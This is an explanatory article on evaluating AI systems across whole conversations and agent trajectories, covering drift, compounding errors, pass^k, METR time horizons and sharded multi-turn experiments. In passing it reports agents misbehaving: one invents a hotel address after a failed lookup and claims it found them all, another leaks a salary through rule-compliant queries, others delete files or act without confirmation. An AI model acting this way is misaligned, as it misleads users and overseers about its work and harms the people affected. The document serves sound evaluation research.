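# Evaluating AI behaviour over whole interactions rather than single outputs

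## What it means to measure a sequence

Most tests of AI systems score one reply at a time. A researcher sends a question to a language model (a program trained to continue text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) and marks the answer. But people often hold conversations with these systems, return the next day with a follow-up, or hand over a job that takes many actions to finish. Evaluation over whole interactions scores the entire conversation, the job or the weeks of use, because a system can do well on each reply and still do badly overall.

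The field has no settled vocabulary, so this section defines a few terms. An *output* is a single reply or action by the system. A *turn* is one user message and the system's reply. An *agent* is a language model that can also act, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, and a *step* is one of its actions and the result. A single turn may contain many steps. For example, when a customer asks for a refund, the agent might look up the order, read the refund policy and issue the payment before it replies. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of every message, action and result from start to finish. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes Claude, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls a set of prompts and responses a "dialogue".

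### The loop

What a system writes becomes part of what it reads next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, call this a feedback process, and write a conversation as a string of user messages U and system replies A: U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂ and so on. Two rules are enough to generate such a string:

Aₜ ~ S(U₁, A₁, …, Uₜ)

Uₜ₊₁ ~ E(U₁, A₁, …, Uₜ, Aₜ)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". On the first line, the system S produces its reply at turn t from everything said so far. The draw is random because these systems usually sample their wording, so the same history can lead to different replies. On the second line, E, which is either the user or the environment an agent works in, responds to what has just happened. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies agent records averaging 24 steps, writes each step as a state, an action and an observation. The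 observation, such as a search result or an error message, takes the place of the user's next message.

A *single-output test* draws one reply, A₁, from S given U₁, and never runs E. By turn ten, the history contains nine of the system's own replies and nine reactions to them, but a single-output test includes no such history. Two systems could therefore earn the same score on opening messages and behave quite differently later.

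El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, write that moving from models to agents changes the question from whether an output is correct to whether the system behaved correctly over time. A single correct output shows that the system can produce that output, so their claim that it proves nothing goes too far. But it is weak evidence of how often the system will do so, and weaker evidence of what the system does after someone replies.

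### How acceptable replies make an unacceptable whole

Single-output tests are not enough to evaluate a trajectory, however many there are, because a trajectory can be bad in at least three ways even when each of its replies is fine.

Small changes can add up to a large error. Suppose a builder asks an assistant to revise a £100,000 cost estimate several times, making each draft slightly leaner. The firm allows each revision to cut up to 4% from the previous draft. The assistant cuts 4% eight times, and the estimate falls to 100,000 × 0.96⁸, or about £72,000. A reviewer who compares each draft only with the one before finds eight acceptable revisions and misses that the final estimate is 28% too low. This kind of gradual change is called *drift*, and it can affect a persona or a goal as well as a number. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare later outputs with the starting point.

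Steps that each fully comply with the rules can also combine into an outcome that nobody would permit. For example, an agent in a personnel office might be allowed to publish the average pay of any group of five or more people. It publishes the average for a team of six, which is £50,000, and later the average for the five members who have been there longer than a year, which is £48,000. Anyone can now work out the new colleague's salary: 6 × £50,000 − 5 × £48,000 = £60,000. Both queries followed the rule, so a filter that checked them one by one would allow both. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, call safety a property of the trajectory because checks on single steps miss risks that build up from individually harmless actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same concern has arisen in company use.

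The remaining route is an early error that later replies build on. A traveller in Leeds writes that her trip starts on 4/5, meaning 4 May. The assistant reads the date in the American order, as 5 April, and suggests flights. Nothing in the first message rules out that reading, so a marker who sees only that message might well accept the reply. The assistant then finds a hotel with free rooms, a train and an open museum, all for 5 April. Each of these later replies is correct given the history, but the traveller can't use the itinerary because it is for the wrong date.

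An agent's failure can start many steps before it shows, as Wang and colleagues stress. One of their example records concerns three hotels in Miami. The agent looks up one hotel's address and the lookup service returns an error. The agent then says it has found all the addresses and gives a street and number for the missing one. Someone who read only that final message would see a complete and confident answer. The fault is visible only when the message is compared with the earlier error.

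Li and colleagues tested how much one early reply can affect the outcome of a conversation. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse on a task given piece by piece than on the same task given in one message. In each, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's recorded messages from that point, and let the model write new replies. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of the conversations. On average, though, replacements at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation left the result unchanged.

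The 63.7% figure somewhat overstates the effect. Li and colleagues chose conversations that had already gone badly, so on pass-or-fail tasks any change in the result had to be an improvement, and each conversation had about six chances to produce one. The experiment shows that a single earlier reply can decide the result, but it gives no reason to think that most replies do.

### Turns that stand alone and turns that do not

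Some conversations can be evaluated one turn at a time. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, then for its population and then for a good book on the Incas, an evaluator can score the three answers separately. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call such conversations *episodic*, meaning that an evaluator can split them into subtasks and judge each in isolation, even if the turns refer to one another. They found that most of the earlier multi-turn tests they reviewed were episodic.

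Their own experiments, which compared giving a task in one message with giving it in several, use conversations in which later turns complete the earlier ones. One starts from a school arithmetic problem. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt in an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The opening message doesn't contain enough information to calculate this, so a question would be a better reply than a number. A system that has been given Jay's rate and target, but not the melting, can correctly work out three hours from the facts so far, and must then revise that answer when the user mentions the melting. Scoring each turn separately would not record whether it did.

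Real conversations mix questions that stand alone with questions that depend on earlier answers. In a travel script that NIST used in a pilot evaluation, the tester asks what there is to do at Baltimore's Inner Harbor, a question that can be understood by itself. The tester also mentions that one friend uses a wheelchair and asks how this changes the preferred way of getting there, which makes sense only given an earlier answer.

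### Five designs

Researchers study these sequences with five kinds of design, which differ mainly in how much of the loop they allow to run.

| Design | What stays constant | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Single-output test | The one input | The one reply |
| Fixed-history test | A ready-made earlier conversation | The next reply only |
| Live-simulation test | The task, the starting state and the instructions to the simulated user | Every reply and action, and everything that comes back |
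| Experiment with people | The task, the system and the rule that assigns people to conditions | What the people do and how the system responds |
| Record of deployment | Nothing, beyond the choice of which records to study | Users, tasks, circumstances and often the version of the system |

A *fixed-history test* takes few resources to run and puts every system in exactly the same position at turn ten. But someone has to write or borrow the first nine turns, and these may contain replies that the system under test would never have given. Its tenth reply then shows how it behaves in a situation it would not have reached. A *live-simulation test* avoids this problem because each system makes its own history. However, two systems may end up in such different conversations that comparing their tenth replies means little, so the evaluator has to compare whole trajectories.

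Scripts fall in between. NIST distinguishes *model testing*, which uses a pre-defined set of prompts, from *field testing*, in which people talk to the application in realistic settings. In one of its model testing scripts, the tester asks for a barbecue recipe, asks again for one that suits a vegetarian, and then says, "Actually, this is what I meant", before asking for a version under $50. The application responds to what the tester says, but the tester's lines are fixed in advance and don't depend on its replies. If the application asks how many guests are coming, it gets no answer until the script reaches the line about eight people.

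Li and colleagues deliberately kept the user's recorded messages the same when they edited the system's replies, so any systematic change in the result must come through the system's own words. They note a limitation of this method, which is that it excludes whatever the user would have said differently. For example, a user who had received "Acknowledged" instead of a wrong answer might well have complained.

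In *experiments with people* and *records of deployment*, real users take the position of E. An experimenter can randomly assign people to work with or without the system, to separate its effect from the habits of those who choose to use it. Records of deployment cover the variety of ordinary use, but usually don't show what would have happened otherwise.

### Simulators, judges and checks

A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the human. In the snowball conversation, Laban and colleagues gave a second model all the pieces of the problem. At each turn, the simulator reads the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits most naturally, rephrases it and sends it, never more than one at a time. If the system under test asks whether the snowballs melt, the simulator can respond with the melting rate, whereas a script would do so only if that piece happened to come next. The conversation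 ends when the system gives the correct answer or the pieces run out.

A *judge* is a language model that scores a reply or a trajectory against written criteria. The evaluator chooses how much of the record the judge sees, and that choice can determine the verdict. *OS-Sentinel* (2025), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, contains three versions of the instructions for a safety judge. The judge rates the current action in one version, a continuous stretch of the record in another, and the entire trajectory in the third, based on a sample of screens and actions. In the personnel office example, a judge of single actions would see one harmless average at a time, while a judge of the whole trajectory could catch the leak if its sample included both queries.

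Evaluators also have to decide what to look for. An *outcome check* scores the final result, and a *process check* scores how the system reached it. For an outcome check, the actual result is better evidence than the system's report of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. El Filali and Bedar similarly recommend checking the mail server's log instead of asking the agent whether it sent the email.

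Outcome checks miss cases where an agent reaches a good result through a bad process. Wang and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent submits a money transfer without first confirming the recipient and the amount. If the account number happens to be right, the money arrives and the agent passes an outcome check. Strict rules, on the other hand, can fail an agent that finds a good solution. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic thought it had found the customer a better solution.

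Finally, a test may measure *capability*, what a system can do, or *propensity*, what it tends to do. Anthropic uses the term "capability evals" for tests of what an agent can do well, and such tests can fairly allow clear instructions and several attempts. Tests of propensity need ordinary conditions. Laban and colleagues did not tell the systems what kind of conversation they were in, because a hint would have altered the default behaviour they wanted to observe. OpenAI likewise writes of reducing a model's "tendency" to take unwanted actions without permission, which concerns how often the model takes them.

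Capability and propensity also need different amounts of evidence. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in one of 200 ordinary runs. That run is enough to show that the agent can delete the files, but the 200 runs give only a weak estimate of how often it does so. The 95% confidence interval is from roughly one run in 8,000 to one in 36.

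## What theory predicts about long sequences

### Independent steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task that needs n correct steps in a row with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it in about 90%. A test of 100 single steps would make this difference look small, because the first agent would typically make one mistake and the second none.

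The same formula gives the number of steps after which an agent's chance of success falls to s, which is n = ln s / ln p. The chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 690 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they fail independently, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Because the result depends on these assumptions, step accuracy alone is a poor guide to success on a long task. If average accuracy is still 99% but one of the hundred steps has only a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing the task drops from 37% to 30%. Average accuracy is also 99% if the agent misunderstands half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on those, but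 makes no mistakes on the others. It then completes 57% of tasks, because its mistakes are concentrated in the same runs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes completes about 90%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Steps can also depend on each other in a more harmful way, when one mistake makes the next more likely. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, studied this problem before today's language models existed. For example, if a car learns from a careful driver who rarely drifts towards the kerb, its training data contains few examples of how to steer away from it. When the car makes a small steering error, it reaches a situation that the data barely covers, and may make a larger error.

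Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the resulting errors grows with the square of the task's length. A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the learner errs with a small probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first error. If the task has T steps, an error at step t spoils all the steps from t to T. Adding up these losses over every possible first error gives roughly

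ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.001, the learner gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A learner that returned to a familiar situation after each error would average only 0.1 and 0.2 errors, respectively.

Both learners have the same 90% chance of a flawless run over 100 steps. The pⁿ formula doesn't distinguish between them, because it gives only the probability that no error occurs. That may be enough for a calculation in which one slip ruins the answer, but not for a long conversation, where a mistake the system corrects at once does much less harm than one it builds on.

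The quadratic bound describes a bad case, and a learner that can recover from mistakes will do better. Ross and Bagnell train the learner over several rounds in which it acts and an expert demonstrates what to do in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. With this training, the upper bound on the number of mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task. One of their methods trains a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. Later methods train a single policy on a growing collection of the situations it has encountered.

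Language models face a similar problem. They first learn to continue text that people wrote, but in a conversation they continue text that they partly wrote themselves.

### Success on every attempt

A company that uses an agent for the same kind of job every day also needs to know how consistently it succeeds. *Pass^k* is the probability that a system succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the measure as a counterpart to *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming tasks where automatic checks can pick out a working program among several. For a refund desk, pass^k is more suitable because a customer who receives the wrong refund gains nothing if another attempt would have succeeded.

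To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The evaluator then averages these quantities over the tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is about 0.62. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is about 0.98. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64 for pass^2. Squaring gives too high an estimate on average because it in effect also pairs each run with itself.

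Two systems with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. If system A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. System B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds with probability 0.6 on the rest, so its average is also 0.8, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.6⁸)/2, or about 0.51. Pass@8 is above 99.9% for both, so it barely distinguishes them. System B is also easier to use safely, since its owner can find out which tasks it sometimes fails and give those to someone else.

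Current agents look more like system B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs by each agent on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, but the reported figure is 46.9%. Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by pass^20. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%.

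The reported pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the paper uses a "plug-in" estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task that an agent solved in 19 of 20 runs contributes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, even though the agent failed once. The paper reports 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model solved 44 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, so the estimator from τ-bench gives 8.7%.

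Pass^k requires each run to be scored as either a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, Laban and colleagues instead compare a system's best and worst runs.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It summarises each AI system by its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a fitted curve gives the system a success rate of 50%.

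Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time, in the same way that a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The probability of success on a task of t minutes is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent with a half-life of one hour could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord took the good fit of this curve as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering from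 earlier mistakes.

The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that Ord reanalysed, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, which is consistently below the prediction.

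Claude Opus 4.5's results were much further from the prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on METR's original tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times as long. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the measurement. According to METR (2026), only 14 of the 170 original tasks took people eight hours or more, and the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Even the low end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, so uncertainty about the 50% horizon alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The fitted curves were also too flat. In a later analysis of its methods, METR (2026) describes a fitting mistake that had lowered the 80% horizons of models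 in general and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest ones. The Opus 4.5 figures date from before the correction in March 2026.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of the newer Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. METR also found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be about 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32.

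If the gap is real, it shows that one constant failure rate doesn't describe the agent's performance on the whole set of tasks. It is tempting to conclude more than this, namely that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's; if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

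However, Ord's original paper contained the main objection to this inference in a footnote. Pooling tasks that have different constant failure rates makes the failure rate appear to fall. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on a fifth of tasks and 7.5 hours on the rest. It would succeed on about 80% of tasks that take 27 minutes and 51% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, almost exactly the Opus 4.5 figures. Its failure rate within each task would be constant, but the pooled rate would fall because the agent tends to fail early on the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones still in progress.

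In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this objection. Whenever the 80% horizon on a curve of the type METR uses is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is happening.

Repeated runs might show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises, success at the two-hour task is less likely, because the model is more likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. Zhao therefore compared pass^2, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs, with single-run success on longer tasks in METR's records. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence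 of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results pointed to a rising rate. Nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

Hamilton's fits are weak evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, and Zhao's are only tentative evidence of the opposite. Zhao's method assumes that repeated runs are independent, that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. The last assumption can't be tested with METR's data, which doesn't include the same task at two lengths.

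The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that both curves fit the data about equally well. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times out of 100 therefore can't work out a safe task length from its 50% horizon.

### Testing the effect of a system's own errors

To avoid the problem of unequal tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one that can continue for any number of turns without its steps becoming harder. The system receives a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names one word, and the system adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. The system doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

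The researchers scored each addition separately from the total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. If a system had wrongly reported 45 instead of 40, and the next word was worth −12, then 33 counted as a correct turn.

The first experiment tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which were told to answer without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its conversations. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversations went on, so the simple formula's assumption of a constant p did not hold.

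This decline has two plausible causes. The system has more text to read on later turns, and that text contains more of its own errors. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which they chose the share of wrong answers, and measured the system's accuracy at turn 100. The histories were all the same length, so any difference in accuracy between them had to come from the errors. Li and colleagues used similar reasoning when they replaced single replies with "Acknowledged", but Sinha and colleagues could vary the number of errors.

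Both causes contributed. With a flawless history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, although larger models lost less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in these large models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to the way language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

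Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same way. The models' input also leaves out their working from earlier turns, and their new working did not refer to their earlier answers.

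The second explanation fits another of their results. A model without reasoning kept going for longer when the researchers hid all but the most recent turns. Hiding earlier turns works for a running total, because the last answer contains everything the system needs, but it would work poorly in a conversation where the user stated an important requirement at the start. Asking models to check their previous total before each answer was less successful. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of space because the checks lengthened the conversation. Reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

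The experiment gives good evidence that a model's own errors can cause more errors, so pⁿ can be too optimistic when p is the accuracy of the first step. It gives weaker evidence that reasoning removes the problem in general, because that result comes from one family of models on one artificial task. Zhao cites later controlled experiments by Hou and colleagues (2025) and Serval (2026) that also study how errors develop within a task.

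Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because Sinha and colleagues had to decide which notes described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it misunderstood the task from the start, in which case the earlier error didn't cause the later one.

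## Experiments that give the same task in one message or in several

Unlike the running-total task, ordinary tasks don't keep every step equally hard, so a system's score may fall over a real conversation because the later questions are harder. Researchers can test for this by giving the system the same task twice, once spread over several messages and once in a single message, called a *matched single-turn control*. If the system fails only in the conversation, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

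### Splitting a task into pieces

The studies in this section build on an experiment that Laban and colleagues published in May 2025. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and cut each into pieces, which they call *shards*. The problem about Jay's snowballs has five shards, one for the goal and four for the details. Together, the shards had to contain everything in the original instruction, and all but the first had to make sense in any order. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand.

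They used the pieces in five kinds of conversation:

| Type | What the system receives in Jay's case |
|---|---|
| Full | The original problem in one message |
| Concatenated | The five pieces as a bulleted list in one message |
| Sharded | One piece per message |
| Recap | One piece per message, then a last message that repeats all five |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, along with all the earlier ones |

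(The last name refers to the growing message, not to Jay.)

The concatenated version tests whether splitting and rewording the task lost any information. If the rewording had dropped the fact that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, a system would fail both the sharded conversation and the concatenated version, for a reason unrelated to turns. A system that succeeds with the full and concatenated versions but fails the sharded one must be having trouble with receiving the information over several turns.

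The researchers also used this check to select instructions. They kept an instruction only if, in trial runs, the average score on the concatenated version was at least 80% of the score on the full one. A high concatenated score in the main experiment is therefore partly due to this filter, though the filter also makes the comparison with sharded conversations fairer.

The experiment covered six tasks. Four were graded pass or fail: writing a Python function, writing a database query, calling software tools and solving a school maths problem. The other two, captioning a table and summarising about twenty documents, were scored on a scale. Fifteen models took part, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of the full, concatenated and sharded versions. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost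 about $5,000.

The scoring favours the sharded conversations in one respect. They continue after a wrong answer, so a model can have several attempts at a pass-or-fail task, while it has only one in the full version.

### Average, best and worst runs

Ten runs of one instruction give ten scores between 0 and 100. From the scores S₁ to S_N, with N = 10, Laban and colleagues calculate three quantities:

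mean performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They then average each quantity over all the instructions. Aptitude measures how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability measures how far its worst runs fall below them.

Averaged over models and tasks, performance was 39% lower in relative terms when the instructions were split across several messages (sharded) than when they were given in full in one message. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. When the pieces were joined in a single message (concatenated), performance averaged 95.1% of that with full instructions, so rewording explains little of the loss. Models that did well on full instructions lost about as large a share of their performance as weaker ones.

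Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%. Reasoning had removed the effect of earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, but it did not prevent the losses here. One difference is that the running-total task never requires the model to guess missing information.

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable and only slightly less able.

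That conclusion needs some care, because percentiles can hide large changes in performance on pass-or-fail tasks. If a model solves an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A model that went from eight successes to two would show no change in either, although its mean would fall from 80 to 20. On these four tasks, aptitude is roughly the share of instructions that a model can solve at least twice in ten attempts. The result shows that models could still do most of the tasks in conversation, but not that their typical run was nearly as good as before.

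The researchers also split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got worse with only two. But neither model got worse at translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each part of a document can mostly be translated on its own, so new sentences don't change the earlier answer. This suggests that splitting a task hurts performance when later messages change what the whole answer should be.

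Making the models' wording less random didn't solve the problem either. A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, with the simulated user's temperature still at 1, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall at all. Even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0, unreliability was around 30. Models can still reply differently to the same input at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

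GPT-4o-mini played the user, classified the replies and extracted the answers. The researchers checked a sample of conversations for its mistakes (200 conversations according to the text, 100 according to a caption). They found errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations, and errors that hurt the model under test in fewer than 2%. These errors are too rare to account for a 39% drop, but the researchers checked only whether GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions, not whether it behaved like a person.

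### Why the models got lost

Laban and colleagues propose four causes, based on patterns in the conversations.

Models answered too early. On the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models nearly always answered at once, so there were too few late answers to compare.

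The models also built on their earlier answers instead of starting again. Final answers in sharded conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to single messages. Even correct programs were longer, averaging 850 characters compared with 668 for single messages.

When language models summarised documents that arrived over several turns, they neglected those from the middle turns. After eight turns, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second and third turns.

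The remaining cause is long replies. On five of the six tasks, a model's runs with the longest replies scored worse than its runs with the shortest replies on the same instruction. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said.

These are mostly correlations. A model may wait before answering when a problem is obviously missing information, and such problems may be easier to get right. Long replies could also result from failure, since unsuccessful conversations continue for more turns and answers tend to get longer as they do. Li and colleagues' experiment, which replaced single replies with "Acknowledged" and left the user's messages unchanged, is better evidence that a model's own replies can worsen its performance.

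The recap and snowball conversations point the same way. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, the average scores were:

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Repeating the user's information helped, but didn't fully make up for spreading the task over several messages. The recap result is the more informative because its last message contains the same list of facts as the concatenated version. The earlier conversation still lowered GPT-4o's score, from 90.9 when it saw the list by itself to 76.6 when it saw the list at the end of a conversation, even though it had already had several chances to succeed by then.

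Recap is hard to use in practice because developers can't predict which message will be the user's last. Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

### Newer models

These 2025 results come from models that have since been replaced. Later studies show that the problem has only partly gone away.

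Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the four pass-or-fail tasks with the pieces in a fixed, logical order. GPT-5.2's average fell from about 91 with full instructions to 48.5 in sharded conversations. (The paper prints the first average as 92.7, but the mean of the four task scores is about 91.) DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched on, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

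A test called Intent-Eval uses 414 tasks from the original experiment. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave these tasks to eight models, both in single messages and split across several. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with single messages to 55.4% when the tasks were split. Several recent models lost little accuracy on code. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 98% to 95%. But both lost more than half of their accuracy on database queries and on tool calls.

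*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studies users who change what they want as well as adding to it. The simulated user can reveal a detail, correct one (a restaurant in Brooklyn, not New York) or switch to a related task (booking the restaurant after finding it). By the last message, the user always wants the original task, so the original answer key still applies. On school maths, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% with a single message, 96.0% after two reveals, 97.0% after two corrections, 87.5% after two switches and 80.5% when a conversation contained two of each. GPT 5.1 showed much the same pattern.

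Tack and colleagues also separated the effect of these changes from the effect of the number of turns. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations that included one reveal, one correction and one switch. It scored 87.5% when three extra turns repeated earlier content, and 82.0% when the three extra turns introduced further changes.

The table lists a few models' scores, first for tasks given in one message and then for tasks given in several. The scores from Tack and colleagues are for the conversations in which the user only revealed details. Their code and database tasks also come from different, harder tests.

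| Study and model | Code | Database queries | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 96.6 → 72.6 | 93.0 → 46.0 | 91.7 → 70.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 83.2 → 39.4 | 96.3 → 49.4 | 94.5 → 69.6 |
| Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 | 86.0 → 80.0 | 80.0 → 76.0 | 99.0 → 96.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 → 93.0 | 94.4 → 43.0 | 95.2 → 76.7 |
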